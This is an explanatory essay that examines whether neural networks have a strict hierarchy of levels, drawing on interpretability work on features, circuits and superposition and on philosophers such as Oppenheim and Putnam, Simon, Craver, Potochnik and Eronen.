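# Levels of description in neural networks: strict hierarchy and complex realisation

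## What levels are and what strict ordering requires

A neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. An automatic procedure called training sets the numbers in those steps, adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs come close to what the designers wanted. The finished program often works well, but an engineer who reads through its numbers learns almost nothing about how it works. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how such networks work. Its researchers may describe the same network in terms of its neurons, its features and circuits, the algorithm it carries out, or its behaviour. They often call these levels, with neurons near the bottom and behaviour at the top.

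The idea of ordered levels comes from the natural sciences, where textbooks place atoms below molecules, molecules below cells and cells below organisms. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether nature has any such ordering, and the same doubt applies to neural networks. Much of the difficulty arises because people use "level" for several largely unrelated relations, and an ordering that holds under one may fail under the others.

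### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that takes in a piece of text and predicts what comes next. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a competent model continues with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, arrives at that word.

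A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. One can picture each list as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number, which is why researchers talk about "directions" inside a network. The lists then pass through a sequence of layers, often several dozen, each containing attention heads and a block of neurons. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For example, a head might carry information about "Dallas" forward to the final "is", where the model has to predict the next word.

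The block of neurons goes by the name MLP, for "multi-layer perceptron", and works on one position at a time. A neuron is a single unit whose output on a given input is one number. It multiplies each entry $x_i$ of the list it receives by a weight $w_i$, adds up the products and a constant $b$, and puts the total through a fixed function $f$, which in the simplest case turns negative totals into zero:

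$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The result $a$ is the neuron's activation. "Activation" can also mean the whole list of numbers that a larger part of the network produces on a given input. Activations change with each new text, while the weights of neurons and attention heads stay fixed after training.

The heads and neurons in each layer add their outputs to the list that reaches that layer, without overwriting it. The resulting running sum, called the residual stream, travels from the first layer to the last. Every layer reads from it, so a head in layer 20 can use what neurons in layer 3 added. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final position into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and "Austin" gets the highest score.

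### What researchers find in the parts

The program does everything with these parts, but none of them obviously stands for Texas. Neurons are typically polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that is active for pictures of both cats and cars. If each neuron stood for one concept, they point out, a researcher could understand a network by cataloguing its neurons and their connections.

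Researchers look for features in neural networks, but they use the term in two ways. A feature can be a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being about Texas, or it can be the direction in the network's activations that represents this property. A direction usually involves many neurons, and each of those neurons contributes to many other directions. This kind of representation is called distributed.

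The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by using directions that overlap slightly. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows roughly exponentially with $n$. Using these lets a network store many more features, though activating one feature also slightly activates its neighbours. This interference does little harm when features are rare, because two that interfere will seldom be present together.

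Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in 2022 with a toy model, which Bereska and Gavves describe. The model compresses a list of features $x$ into a shorter list $h = Wx$, then approximates the original as $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$, where $W$ is a table of weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training penalises errors on important features more heavily. With five features and two dimensions, the model represented more features as the features became rarer. For large language models, superposition is still a hypothesis, though most of the field works on the assumption that it is roughly right.

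If features lie along overlapping directions, researchers can try to find them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained to rewrite the original network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Each direction on the list, with its activation, is called a latent, and researchers hope that latents match the features the original network uses. To test whether a part of the network matters, researchers use ablation, which means switching the part off or replacing its output and then running the network again. If the answer changes, the part contributed to it. If the answer stays the same, the part may not have contributed, or other parts may have made up for its loss.

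A circuit is a set of connected parts or features that together carry out a task. To find the circuit behind "Austin", Lindsey and colleagues used the method from Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues' *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, as a more readable stand-in for the model's MLP neurons. They then mapped which features influenced which others on this one sentence. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features, together with features for "capital", activated features that make the model more likely to output "Austin".

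They then tested the map on the real model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model produced words that were not capitals. In the most telling test, they ran the sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, noted which features stood for California, and substituted those for the Texas features in the original run. The model then answered "Sacramento".

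There is good evidence of a Texas step between Dallas and Austin, but Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut alongside the two-step route for the same sentence. Their method took the attention patterns as given, and it gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Four relations that go by one name

In *Levels*, the philosopher Craver asks three questions of anyone who uses the word "level": what sort of thing is on the levels, what makes one thing higher than another, and what puts two things on the same level. In interpretability, the answers vary among at least four relations.

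The simplest relation is part to whole. A neuron is part of an MLP block, the block is part of a layer, and the layer is part of the network. The items are objects, and the higher one contains the lower. A whole often has properties that none of its parts has: a table can weigh ten kilograms though no piece of it does. Parthood gives no useful answer to Craver's third question. Two neurons in different layers do not contain each other, but that does not determine whether they share a level.

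Realisation is the relation between a property and the other properties that make it the case in a given instance. On most accounts, the related properties belong to the same thing. Craver borrows an example from a cookbook, which explained that a microwave sets the molecules in soup moving and that their friction then heats the soup. This mistakes one state of affairs for a cause and its effect, because the motion of the molecules realises the heat. Likewise, when Claude 3.5 Haiku represents Texas, a pattern of activations realises that state rather than causing it a moment later.

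A third usage goes back to David Marr, who studied vision and in 1982 distinguished three levels of analysis for any system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system works out, and why. The algorithmic level covers the steps and representations by which it does so, and the level of implementation covers the physical machinery, or in a network the weights and activations, that carry the steps out. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, applied the scheme to the way language models recall facts. They define a fact as a triple of subject, relation and attribute, such as France, capital, Paris. The computation is then to supply the attribute when the other two are given. One candidate algorithm raises the scores of everything associated with France and of everything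 associated with "capital", combines the scores, and picks the highest. For the implementation they point to MLP layers, in which one set of weights can detect a pattern and a matching set can add the associated information. (They also insert a level of "primitive" operations above the implementation, so in their hands Marr's three levels become four.)

The Dallas sentence shows why computation and algorithm need separate descriptions. A model could look up the state Dallas is in and then that state's capital, or it could have memorised that sentences like this one end in "Austin". On this input the two algorithms compute the same thing, and Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to run something like both at once.

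Lastly, descriptions differ in abstraction, meaning how much detail they leave out. The full map that Lindsey and colleagues drew for the Dallas sentence was too complicated to follow, so they grouped related features by hand and published a simple diagram with boxes such as "Texas" and "capital". The diagram is more abstract than the map, which already simplifies the model. The items being ordered here are representations of the same thing. The philosopher of science Potochnik, in *Our World Isn’t Organized into Levels*, stresses that anything, large or small, can be described more or less abstractly. She adds that people can leave out different details. One account of a network might ignore attention and another might ignore the MLP blocks, and neither would then be more abstract than the other.

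Philosophers disagree about what kind of levels Marr's are. Craver treats them as levels of realisation: the hardware realises the algorithm, which in the right context realises the computation. Potochnik, following Luciano Floridi, counts them as levels of abstraction. Realisation would be a relation in the network itself, whereas abstraction is a relation among descriptions of it. There is a case for distinguishing Marr's levels from both. Vilas and colleagues observe that researchers can describe the implementation alone in terms of neurons, circuits or whole modules, so the degree of abstraction varies even within one of Marr's levels. His levels are also not related as parts to wholes, since an algorithm is not part of the computation it carries out.

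### Why layers are not levels

A transformer's layers are stages of processing, although they look more like levels than anything else in the network because they are numbered and diagrams stack them. Each layer is a piece of the network, not a description of it with some details left out. Layer 9 adds its output to the residual stream, and layer 10 then uses the result. Layer 9 therefore comes before layer 10 and causally affects it, whereas Craver notes that things related by realisation or composition are not earlier or later than one another. Nor does layer 10 contain layer 9, since both are parts of the network. In Marr's scheme, all the layers fall under implementation.

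Neuroscientists have long used "hierarchy" in this other sense. Burnston and Haueis's *Evolving Concepts of “Hierarchy” in Systems Neuroscience* describes a processing hierarchy in which cells in the first visual area of the cortex respond to features such as the orientation of an edge, cells in later areas respond to whole shapes, and cells in still later areas respond to kinds of object, such as hands or faces. A cell that responds to faces receives signals from the cells that respond to edges, directly or through other cells, but it is not made of them. Something similar may hold in a transformer, where a feature in a late layer can represent a more general property than a feature in an early one. This difference in what the features represent does not make the later layer a "higher-level" object than the earlier one.

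### Five conditions for a strict hierarchy

A strict hierarchy of levels would have to meet the five conditions below. They are reconstructed from the philosophical literature, and no single text contains all five. Most of them go back to 1958, when *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis*, by Oppenheim and Putnam, described how all of science might one day reduce to physics. It proposed six levels: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular living things and social groups. Suppose someone wants to assign a level to every item in a neural network in the same spirit.

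*Single placement* means each item gets one level. Oppenheim and Putnam counted a cell as belonging to the atomic level too, because it decomposes into atoms, but they gave everything one "proper" level, the highest to which it belongs. Potochnik objects that a sodium ion may be an independent part of an elephant or of a simple salt solution, so its level would depend on what it composes and might change over time. Miller (2024), in *Looking for Levels*, finds nothing odd in that. A folder on a computer can move to another place in the file system and still have a definite place at every moment. This seems right, but it doesn't rule out the more awkward possibility that an item belongs on two levels at once.

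*Total order* means that of any two levels, one is higher. Parthood alone gives a partial order, as Miller notes, because it ranks a thing only against its own parts and the wholes that contain it. It doesn't rank an attention head in layer 5 against a neuron in layer 12, so some further principle would have to settle whether they share a level. Layer numbers satisfy both conditions described so far, which may be why layers are so easy to mistake for levels.

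Layer numbers fail the next requirement, *stepwise composition*, which is that everything above the bottom level consist wholly of items from the level just below. Oppenheim and Putnam imposed nearly the same requirement, and thought it utopian to suppose that a science could be reduced while skipping the level immediately beneath it. Exceptions are easy to find in biology. *Levels of Organization in Biology* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives the example of blood, which contains water and vitamins directly, not just as parts of cells. Potochnik and McGill point out in *The Limitations of Hierarchical Organization* (2012) that tissues contain large molecules that hold their cells together. Miller calls the requirement the "adjacency stricture" and would drop it, since geologists speak of rock layers without insisting that the same layers always touch. He may well be right about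 levels in general, but a strict hierarchy needs the requirement, because otherwise a complete inventory of one level would not cover what the next level up consists of. In a network, a circuit made partly of features and partly of whole attention heads would be an exception if heads and features sit on different levels.

*Realisation by parts* is the condition that the properties and arrangement of a thing's own parts fix its properties, so two things whose parts match in both respects must match in everything else. Oppenheim and Putnam don't list this condition, but their programme depends on it. They wanted theories about the parts of things to explain whatever theories about the wholes explain, which cannot work if some of a whole's properties depend on its surroundings.

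The last condition, *uniqueness*, is that the ordering stays the same whatever question a researcher asks. Oppenheim and Putnam wanted one list of levels for all of science, with one lowest level. Potochnik and McGill counter with the example of a squirrel and an oak tree, which Miller discusses. Both are individual organisms, so in that respect they share a level. But they differ so much in size and lifespan that an oak interacts in effect with a whole population of squirrels, and an ecologist who sorts by scale will place them at different levels. For networks, uniqueness would mean that a researcher studying how a model does arithmetic and one studying how it recalls capitals must find the same levels in the same order.

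### Multiple and complex realisation

Two kinds of realisation are relevant to these conditions, but only one could violate them. In multiple realisation, different properties realise the same higher-level property in different instances. Potochnik and McGill use the example of camouflage, which some animals achieve through pigmented cells and others through body shape or materials from their surroundings. Similarly, two language models could represent Texas with quite different patterns of activation.

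Multiple realisation does not by itself undermine hierarchy, although people sometimes think it does. Realisation by parts requires only that the parts fix the property of the whole, so many arrangements of parts can fix the same property, much as countless arrangements of molecules give soup the same temperature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Wimsatt, one of the best-known defenders of levels, counts multiple realisation among their typical features. It causes difficulties only if the realisers are on different levels, a possibility that Potochnik and McGill also raise.

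Potochnik introduced the notion of complex realisation in *Levels of Explanation Reconceived* (2010). In complex realisation, a complicated combination of properties realises a single instance of a higher-level property, and these properties need not belong to the parts of the thing that has it. In her later example of a camouflaged fish, properties of the fish, its immediate environment and its potential predators jointly realise its camouflage. If the fish moves from dark gravel to white sand, it may stop being camouflaged even though its parts have not changed. Potochnik's case against levels builds on examples of this sort.

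## The case for a strict hierarchy of features and circuits

Oppenheim and Putnam divided nature into levels because they wanted explanations to build on one another. They used the term micro-reduction for cases where a theory about parts explains what a theory about wholes had explained, and they required any extra complexity to be justified by extra explanatory power.

Micro-reductions can be chained together, so Oppenheim and Putnam did not need to skip levels. Scientists might explain a regularity in psychology by the behaviour of neurons, the neurons by their chemistry, and the chemistry by atomic physics. If every step succeeds, atomic physics explains the regularity in principle, though nobody could do the calculation in a single step.

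They also saw how someone might cheat. One could call an atom "Tran" if it belongs to a transparent substance, and then explain the transparency of water by saying that all its atoms are Tran. To block this, they tied each level to the properties that scientists already use to describe things at that level. Someone could use the same trick with a neural network. Saying "this neuron helps to represent Texas" does not explain how the network represents Texas, and a real explanation could use only activations and weights.

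Oppenheim and Putnam offered all this as a working hypothesis and wanted people to judge it on its record. Part of the record they cited in 1958 was an early artificial neural network designed by McCulloch and Pitts. It was made of simple units, each either firing or silent, and could carry out sequences of logical operations. Oppenheim and Putnam thought such networks might one day explain memory and exact thinking in terms of neurons.

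### Why complex systems might have levels

Oppenheim and Putnam took their six levels from the sciences of their day. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) gave a general reason to expect levels in almost any kind of complex system.

Simon imagined two watchmakers whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Tempus has to assemble a watch in one go, and if the phone rings, the unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred as each part is added, Tempus completes about 44 attempts in a million ($0.99^{1000}$), while Hora completes about nine in ten of his small assemblies ($0.99^{10}$). By Simon's rough estimate, Tempus needs about four thousand times as long per watch. He didn't want biologists to take the number seriously,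 but he did think evolution reaches complex forms much sooner when there are stable intermediate ones. Most of the complex things we find should therefore consist of subsystems, which consist of smaller subsystems in turn.

Such systems tend to be what Simon called nearly decomposable. An example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, fairly good insulation between rooms, and flimsy partitions dividing each room into cubicles. Let $r_{ij}$ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle $i$ to cubicle $j$ per degree of temperature difference. This rate is large if the cubicles share a partition, smaller than some small number $\varepsilon$ if the wall of a room separates them, and zero if they don't touch. A system is nearly decomposable when its elements sort into groups with all the large coefficients inside groups and only small ones between them.

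If the cubicles in a building's rooms start at different temperatures, each room evens out within hours, almost regardless of the temperatures in neighbouring rooms. The rooms take days to even out with one another, but once each has evened out internally, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building. So interactions within a group are stronger and faster than interactions between groups. In the short run each group behaves almost independently, and in the long run it depends on the others only through aggregates such as their average temperature.

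Levels appear when the strengths of the interactions fall into separate bands. In Simon's example from chemistry, covalent bonds are generally the strongest, followed by ionic bonds, hydrogen bonds and van der Waals forces. If $\varepsilon$ is just below the strength of a covalent bond, the atoms fall into groups that are molecules. If it is lowered further, molecules join into larger groups. Lowering $\varepsilon$ can merge groups but never split them, so the groupings are nested and run in a single order from finest to coarsest.

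This goes a long way towards a strict hierarchy. Every larger group consists wholly of smaller ones, which gives total order and stepwise composition. There is also some support for realisation by parts, because what a room does in the short run depends almost entirely on its own cubicles. The levels are unique only if there are real gaps between the bands and everyone measures strength in the same way. Otherwise, the number of levels depends on the choice of $\varepsilon$.

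Not all of this argument applies to transformers. A transformer runs through its layers once for each token it produces and never settles into an equilibrium, so the part about speed has no obvious counterpart. The residual stream is another worry, because it lets any layer influence every later one. Simon found a similar problem in economics, where consumers have strong links with most industries, and he adjusted his notion of decomposability to allow for it. A defender of levels could treat the residual stream as a similar exception if most parts of the network are unaffected by most of what passes along it.

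### From cells to circuits

Interpretability got its own version of the layered picture from Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*. They modelled it on the cell theory of Theodor Schwann, who in 1839 made three claims about cells, two of which biologists still accept. The three claims in *Zoom In* are deliberately speculative. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and correspond to directions. Weights connect features into circuits. And similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. (A single network could have strict levels even if the last claim were false.)

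Their best-known example comes from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. One neuron in its later middle layers detects cars. Its incoming weights make it activate more strongly when wheels appear in the lower part of its patch of the image or windows appear in the upper part. The next layer has no dedicated car neuron. Instead, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs, another case of superposition, so if any unit persists from one layer to the next, it is the feature rather than the neuron.

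A wheel detector feeds into a car detector but is not part of it, even though wheels are parts of cars. Both detectors are features, and they are parts of the circuit that connects them, as is the window detector. The strict hierarchy is therefore best read as running from features to circuits to whatever larger things circuits make up, not from edge detectors to wheel detectors to car detectors.

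The strongest evidence in *Zoom In* concerns a family of neurons that detect curves. Olah and colleagues inferred an algorithm for detecting curves from the weights, set new weights by hand to implement it, and got detectors that behaved much like the originals. Oppenheim and Putnam had counted this sort of synthesis, building a whole from its parts under controlled conditions, as strong evidence that the parts determine the whole. So the experiment supports realisation by parts, at least for one small circuit. But the original neurons also had many smaller incoming weights whose role nobody understood.

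Bereska and Gavves kept the comparison with biology and likened features to cells. They define features as units of representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. The comparison is loose, since cells have parts, but the definition gives the hierarchy a bottom level if anything meets it. They also describe a way around the problem that features share neurons, which is to think of a network with superposition as a compressed version of a larger, sparser network in which every neuron stands for one feature. The levels would then belong to the larger network, and the neurons of the actual network would not correspond to individual features.

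The evidence for levels above circuits consists only of hints. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) compares work on circuits to the study of tiny veins and asks whether networks also have something like a heart or a respiratory system. Most of his candidates for these larger structures come from vision models. Features often form families, such as curve detectors for different orientations, and the weights between families follow the same pattern. In networks whose designers split some layers into separate branches, similar neurons gather in the same branch. A small experiment suggested that neurons organise themselves in a similar way even without branches, roughly as one would expect from near-decomposability.

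Olah suspects that superposition is why the branch result breaks down in later layers. Interference is lowest when the network overlaps features that have little to do with each other, but overlapping them this way would scramble any larger pattern. He expects researchers to find the structure once they can undo superposition, though he calls everything in the essay extremely speculative.

### Taking a network apart

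The current programme is less committed to particular units. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by 29 researchers, describes reverse engineering in three steps that would apply equally to an engine or a piece of software. Researchers decompose the network into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and then test those hypotheses. If the hypotheses fail, they revise the descriptions or the decomposition. Lindsey and colleagues followed the same steps with the Dallas sentence, and one of their tests was the swap from Texas to California.

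Decomposition comes first because a network may work in ways nobody would guess. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. People might do this by carrying, but the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. Someone looking for carrying could easily have missed it.

In their review, Sharkey and colleagues write of carving a network "at its joints", a metaphor that pluralists about levels reject. They deny that the joints are neurons, attention heads or layers. Attention heads, like neurons, are polysemantic, some representations seem to extend over several layers, and experiments that edit whole layers suggest that a layer is too coarse a unit. They see broad agreement that how to split networks into basic units is still a central unsolved problem, but they don't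 seriously consider that there may be no correct way to do it.

### Reuse

One reason to think there is a correct way to divide a network into features and circuits comes from training. A model that memorised an answer for each sentence about state capitals would need an enormous number of separate mechanisms, and would fail on sentences it hadn't seen. Another model could cover them all with two mechanisms, one that goes from cities to states and one that goes from states to capitals. According to Sharkey and colleagues, a fundamental hypothesis of deep learning is that networks generalise because they share computation in this way.

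Training may also find reusable parts more easily than large, tailor-made ones. Simon considers a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each. Opening it by blind search would take about fifty billion billion tries on average, but if each dial clicks at its correct setting, about 500 are enough. Training gives somewhat similar feedback, because a part that helps a little reduces the network's error a little. Olah speculates that complex circuits may be out of reach until there are simpler ones to build on.

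This argument mainly supports stepwise composition. It also gives single placement a little support, since a part that does the same job everywhere is easy to assign to one level. But reuse fits poorly with tidy nesting. Each of Hora's units goes into one watch, whereas Texas features might take part in dozens of circuits, which would then overlap. A network also doesn't have to build only from shared parts, as the shortcut from Dallas to Austin suggests.

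### Sparse activity

A second argument starts from the premise that each feature is active on only a small fraction of inputs, as superposition requires. When a model completes the sentence about Dallas, its machinery for French grammar or protein folding should be irrelevant. If one could remove that machinery without changing the answer, it must be separable from the machinery that produced the answer. The division into parts would then be a fact about the network, which supports uniqueness. If the active parts are enough to produce the behaviour, that supports realisation by parts. Methods that split a network's weights into components rely on much the same idea.

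Sparse activity alone does not guarantee that a network has stable parts. If every input to a network of 1,000 neurons used a different, arbitrary set of 100, nine tenths of the network would be idle on each input, but no group of neurons would reliably switch on and off together. The argument also needs the premise that the same combinations recur across many inputs. Superposition is a further complication, because a few active features can activate many neurons. Any separation would then show up among the features and might be invisible among the neurons.

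### Adding up local findings

The remaining argument is that researchers need a strict hierarchy to explain a model's behaviour through its circuits. Olah and colleagues chose to study small circuits because claims about them are easy to test. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. But a circuit is a tiny fraction of a network, and they hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break claims about a model's behaviour down into claims about circuits. This is cumulative micro-reduction in a new setting, and it depends on stepwise composition and realisation by parts. Without stepwise composition, a complete list of circuits could still leave out something that the behaviour depends on. A circuit might also behave differently in the network than when researchers study it alone, unless realisation by parts holds.

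Potochnik and McGill remark that many scientists treat lower-level theories as more secure than higher-level ones but seldom defend this view in writing. Olah defends it with an example from vision models. Suppose a researcher suspects that a layer represents dog heads and trains a simple classifier to detect them from the layer's activations. The classifier may succeed even if the layer represents only snouts, fur and eyes, because together these predict a dog's head very well. Researchers who start from a high-level hypothesis can easily find evidence for it even when it is false, so Olah wants to check such hypotheses against an account of the smaller parts.

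This argument is a good reason to study small parts closely, but it doesn't show that the parts together account for the whole network. That a hierarchy is useful to researchers is no evidence that networks have one. Simon left open whether we understand the world because it is hierarchical, or whether it looks hierarchical because we fail to notice or understand whatever isn't. The argument also doesn't support the claim that there is only one correct list of parts, since two quite different lists might each account for the same network.

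Finding all of a model's features is also a practical problem. Olah estimates in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that a sparse autoencoder with 13 million features had probably missed at least a hundred times as many. The autoencoder had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but the model also contained information about small coffee shops there.

### What the view predicts

If networks have a bottom level of units, then different methods for finding units should converge on the same list, and so should smaller and larger versions of one method. The view would be less plausible if larger versions kept splitting the units further, or if two equally good methods divided the same network differently.

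If the hierarchy is strict, circuits should consist of features and the connections between them, with little left over. Ablating everything outside a circuit should preserve the behaviour, on new inputs as well as those used to find the circuit. Near-decomposability implies that interactions should be strong within groups and weak between them, with a clear gap in strength, so that removing one group damages one ability and mostly spares the others. Realisation by parts would be doubtful if the same features, in the same arrangement, represented different things depending on the rest of the network or the input text. Uniqueness implies that researchers who start from different tasks should find the same levels, and that rival accounts of the algorithm a network runs should not all pass the same tests.

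A poor match between features and neurons, heads or layers would weaken the case less, since Sharkey and colleagues have already given up on those as the basic units. A failure to find larger structures is harder to interpret, because as long as the tools are imperfect, anyone who shares Olah's expectation can reply that superposition is still hiding them. A fairer test is whether the units become more stable and the circuits easier to separate as methods capture more of what a network computes.

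## Levels as mechanisms nested inside one another

Craver is the best-known defender of a more modest view of levels, which he calls levels of mechanisms. On this view, things consist of working parts, which consist of smaller working parts, but there is no single hierarchy in which everything has a place.

In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich describe a mechanism as a collection of things whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for some phenomenon. For example, a roundworm backs up if you touch it on the head. Sensory neurons turn the touch into an electrical signal, other neurons relay it, and muscles contract. These neurons and muscles, acting together in this way, are the mechanism for backing up. Each mechanism is for something the worm does, not for the worm itself, and different mechanisms may involve different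 parts.

Interpretability researchers have taken this idea from philosophers. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) uses a similar definition by Bechtel and Abrahamsen, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines the field partly by its search for causal mechanisms.

On Craver's account, one activity is at a lower level than another if and only if it is a component of the mechanism for it. His main example, an animal learning its way around a maze, has four levels. The hippocampus, a brain region, forms a map of the maze, stronger connections between cells in the hippocampus help to form the map, and certain receptor molecules help to strengthen the connections. A part must contribute to the activity to count as a component, so a pool player's hair is not a component of the mechanism for the winning shot, even though it is part of the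 player.

### A test for working parts

In 2007 Craver proposed a test, called mutual manipulability, for telling working parts from parts that are merely present. If X is the candidate and S is the whole, three conditions are together sufficient:

1. X is part of S.
2. Some change to what X does changes what S does.
3. Some change to what S does changes what X does.

Scientists routinely satisfy the last condition by giving the whole a task and observing the part. For example, a neuroscientist might put an animal in a maze and record from its hippocampus.

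Suppose a researcher suspects that an attention head in layer 20 carries information about Dallas to the final "is" in "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The behaviour to explain is naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. The head is part of the network, so the first condition holds.

To test the second condition, the researcher could replace the head's output with its average output on unrelated text and check whether the score for "Austin" falls. For a more precise test, the researcher could repeat Lindsey and colleagues' Oakland swap on this head's output alone and check whether the score for "Sacramento" rises.

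For the third condition, the researcher leaves the head unchanged and varies the task. The model reads many sentences that require a capital as the answer, and many others that mention cities in similar wording but require a different kind of answer. If the head is a working part, its activity should differ between the two sets. It might draw on the city's position in the text mainly when the answer is a capital.

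Both experiments are needed. A head might respond reliably to requests for capitals even though no later part of the network uses its output. Another part might add the same numbers to the residual stream whatever the text, and ablating it might ruin everything the model does, including naming capitals. The model would need that part to work at all, but the part would have no specific role in naming capitals.

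*A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* summarises a conceptual problem with the test. The test takes its notion of an experiment from a theory of causation in which an experimenter must be able to change one variable independently of the other. Baumgartner and Casini objected in 2017 that this is impossible when one variable is part of the other.

Craver and colleagues responded by revising the test. They now treat the activity of the whole as a process that runs from an input to an output. Experimenters can change the input and observe the part, or change the part and observe the output, and both are ordinary causal experiments. Something is a component if it lies on a causal path between the input and the output. This fits a transformer well, since everything of interest happens between the text and the scores for the next token.

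*Rethinking interlevel experiments* objects that the revision turns components into intermediate causes and so abandons the hierarchy. Craver and colleagues maintain that the whole process is still at a higher level than the activities that make it up. That seems right, but calling the process "higher" then means little more than that it includes those activities.

### Neural networks as mechanisms

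Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that researchers should study complex AI systems more as biologists study organisms than as engineers study machines. Designers choose how many layers a network has, but training determines how it works. A component can be anything that does a job, including a circuit or a distributed representation. Researchers divide a behaviour into sub-tasks, look for the parts that carry them out and, if possible, rebuild the system from what they have learned. Repeating this on the parts should reveal a nested hierarchy like Craver's.

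Their main example is the family of curve detectors that Olah and colleagues studied in InceptionV1. The circuit involves about 50,000 weights across five layers, but its outline is simple. Neurons that respond to simple oriented patterns feed into rough line detectors, which feed into detectors for lines and early curves, and these feed into the curve detectors. To check whether the neurons were only recognising a few particular curved objects, the researchers tested them on artificial images. The neurons responded to curves of any colour, whether or not the shape was filled in.

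This is good evidence for a mechanism but shows little nesting. Line detectors are not parts of curve detectors, just as wheel detectors are not parts of car detectors. The hierarchy consists of the circuit, the families of similar neurons within it, and the individual neurons. It also stops at the fifth layer, well short of the network's task of classifying whole photographs.

Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI) extends the approach to language models. He holds that networks form nested hierarchies of mechanisms, but that the lowest level depends on practical considerations and the interests of whoever wants the explanation. A developer looking for an error may need to go down to individual weights, while a user may only want a rough outline. Oppenheim and Putnam, by contrast, intended their lowest level to be the same for everyone.

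Rabiza gives two replies to the objection that a neural network is not a mechanism. The objection is that mechanists usually have physical systems in mind, whereas a network is a mathematical object, and the computer that runs it seldom has a separate physical component for each neuron. First, a description of a network can serve as a "mechanism sketch", which leaves out physical details that a complete explanation would include. Second, philosophers already explain what a Turing machine computes by the functions and organisation of its parts, although a Turing machine is also a mathematical idealisation. These replies are probably enough for interpretability, where researchers intervene on activations and rarely need to know which transistors hold them.

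Another worry is that networks spread every function over so many neurons that they have no separable components. Kästner and Crook reply that a system can be more or less decomposable, and that researchers can only find out how decomposable a network is by trying to decompose it.

### When two things share a level

Craver's account defines when one thing is at a lower level than another, but Eronen (2015) argues in *Levels of Organization* that it cannot determine when two things are at the *same* level. Craver had suggested in 2007 that two components of a mechanism share a level if neither is a component of the other. Eronen applies this criterion to the retina, where two kinds of cell, rods and cones, help turn light into electrical signals. Neither contains the other, so they share a level, as expected.

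The sodium channels inside a rod create a problem for this account. Blocking a channel changes how the retina responds to light, and shining light on the retina changes what the channel does, so the channel passes Craver's test for being a component of the whole mechanism. No cone contains the channel or is part of it, so the channel is on the same level as the cones. The cones are on the same level as the rods. It follows, absurdly, that the channel is on the same level as the rod that contains it.

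Craver could avoid this by counting only direct components, meaning those that are not components of another component. Rods and cones would then share a level, and the channel would be at a lower one. But a channel in a rod could no longer share a level with an identical channel in a cone, because they are direct components of different things.

The same dilemma arises in the Dallas example if the model has one circuit for going from cities to states and another for going from states to capitals. Under the looser rule, a Dallas feature in the first circuit is at the same level as the entire second circuit, and therefore at the same level as its own circuit. Under the stricter rule, it shares no level with a feature in the second circuit that promotes "Austin". Under either rule, there is no such thing as "the level of features", though interpretability researchers use the phrase freely.

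Craver has since dropped the requirement, and now says that levels of mechanisms come with no positive account of what puts two things at the same level. Eronen finds this unsatisfying, because a theory in which things can be on different levels but never on the same one hardly seems to be about levels. He would rather speak of composition (what is part of what) and, separately, of scale, such as size or speed. He also doubts that scientists would miss the word "level" much, because the phrase "cellular level" appeared in under 3.5% of articles in *The Journal of Neuroscience* over ten years.

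Eronen seems to be right about ordinary usage, but Craver's ordering still holds, because an attention head can be a working part of a behaviour whether or not anything else is at the same level. Eronen's substitute also works less well for networks, where physical size is irrelevant and the nearest equivalent is perhaps the number of weights involved.

### Hierarchies that cross

Dewhurst and Isaac (2021), in *The Ups and Downs of Mechanism Realism*, argue that local hierarchy realism is false. This is their term for the view that each phenomenon has a single correct hierarchy, even if levels are relative to a phenomenon. They combine this view with a principle that many mechanists accept, that causes and their effects are always on the same level. The reasoning for the principle is that a whole already includes what its parts do, so it can't also cause them to do it.

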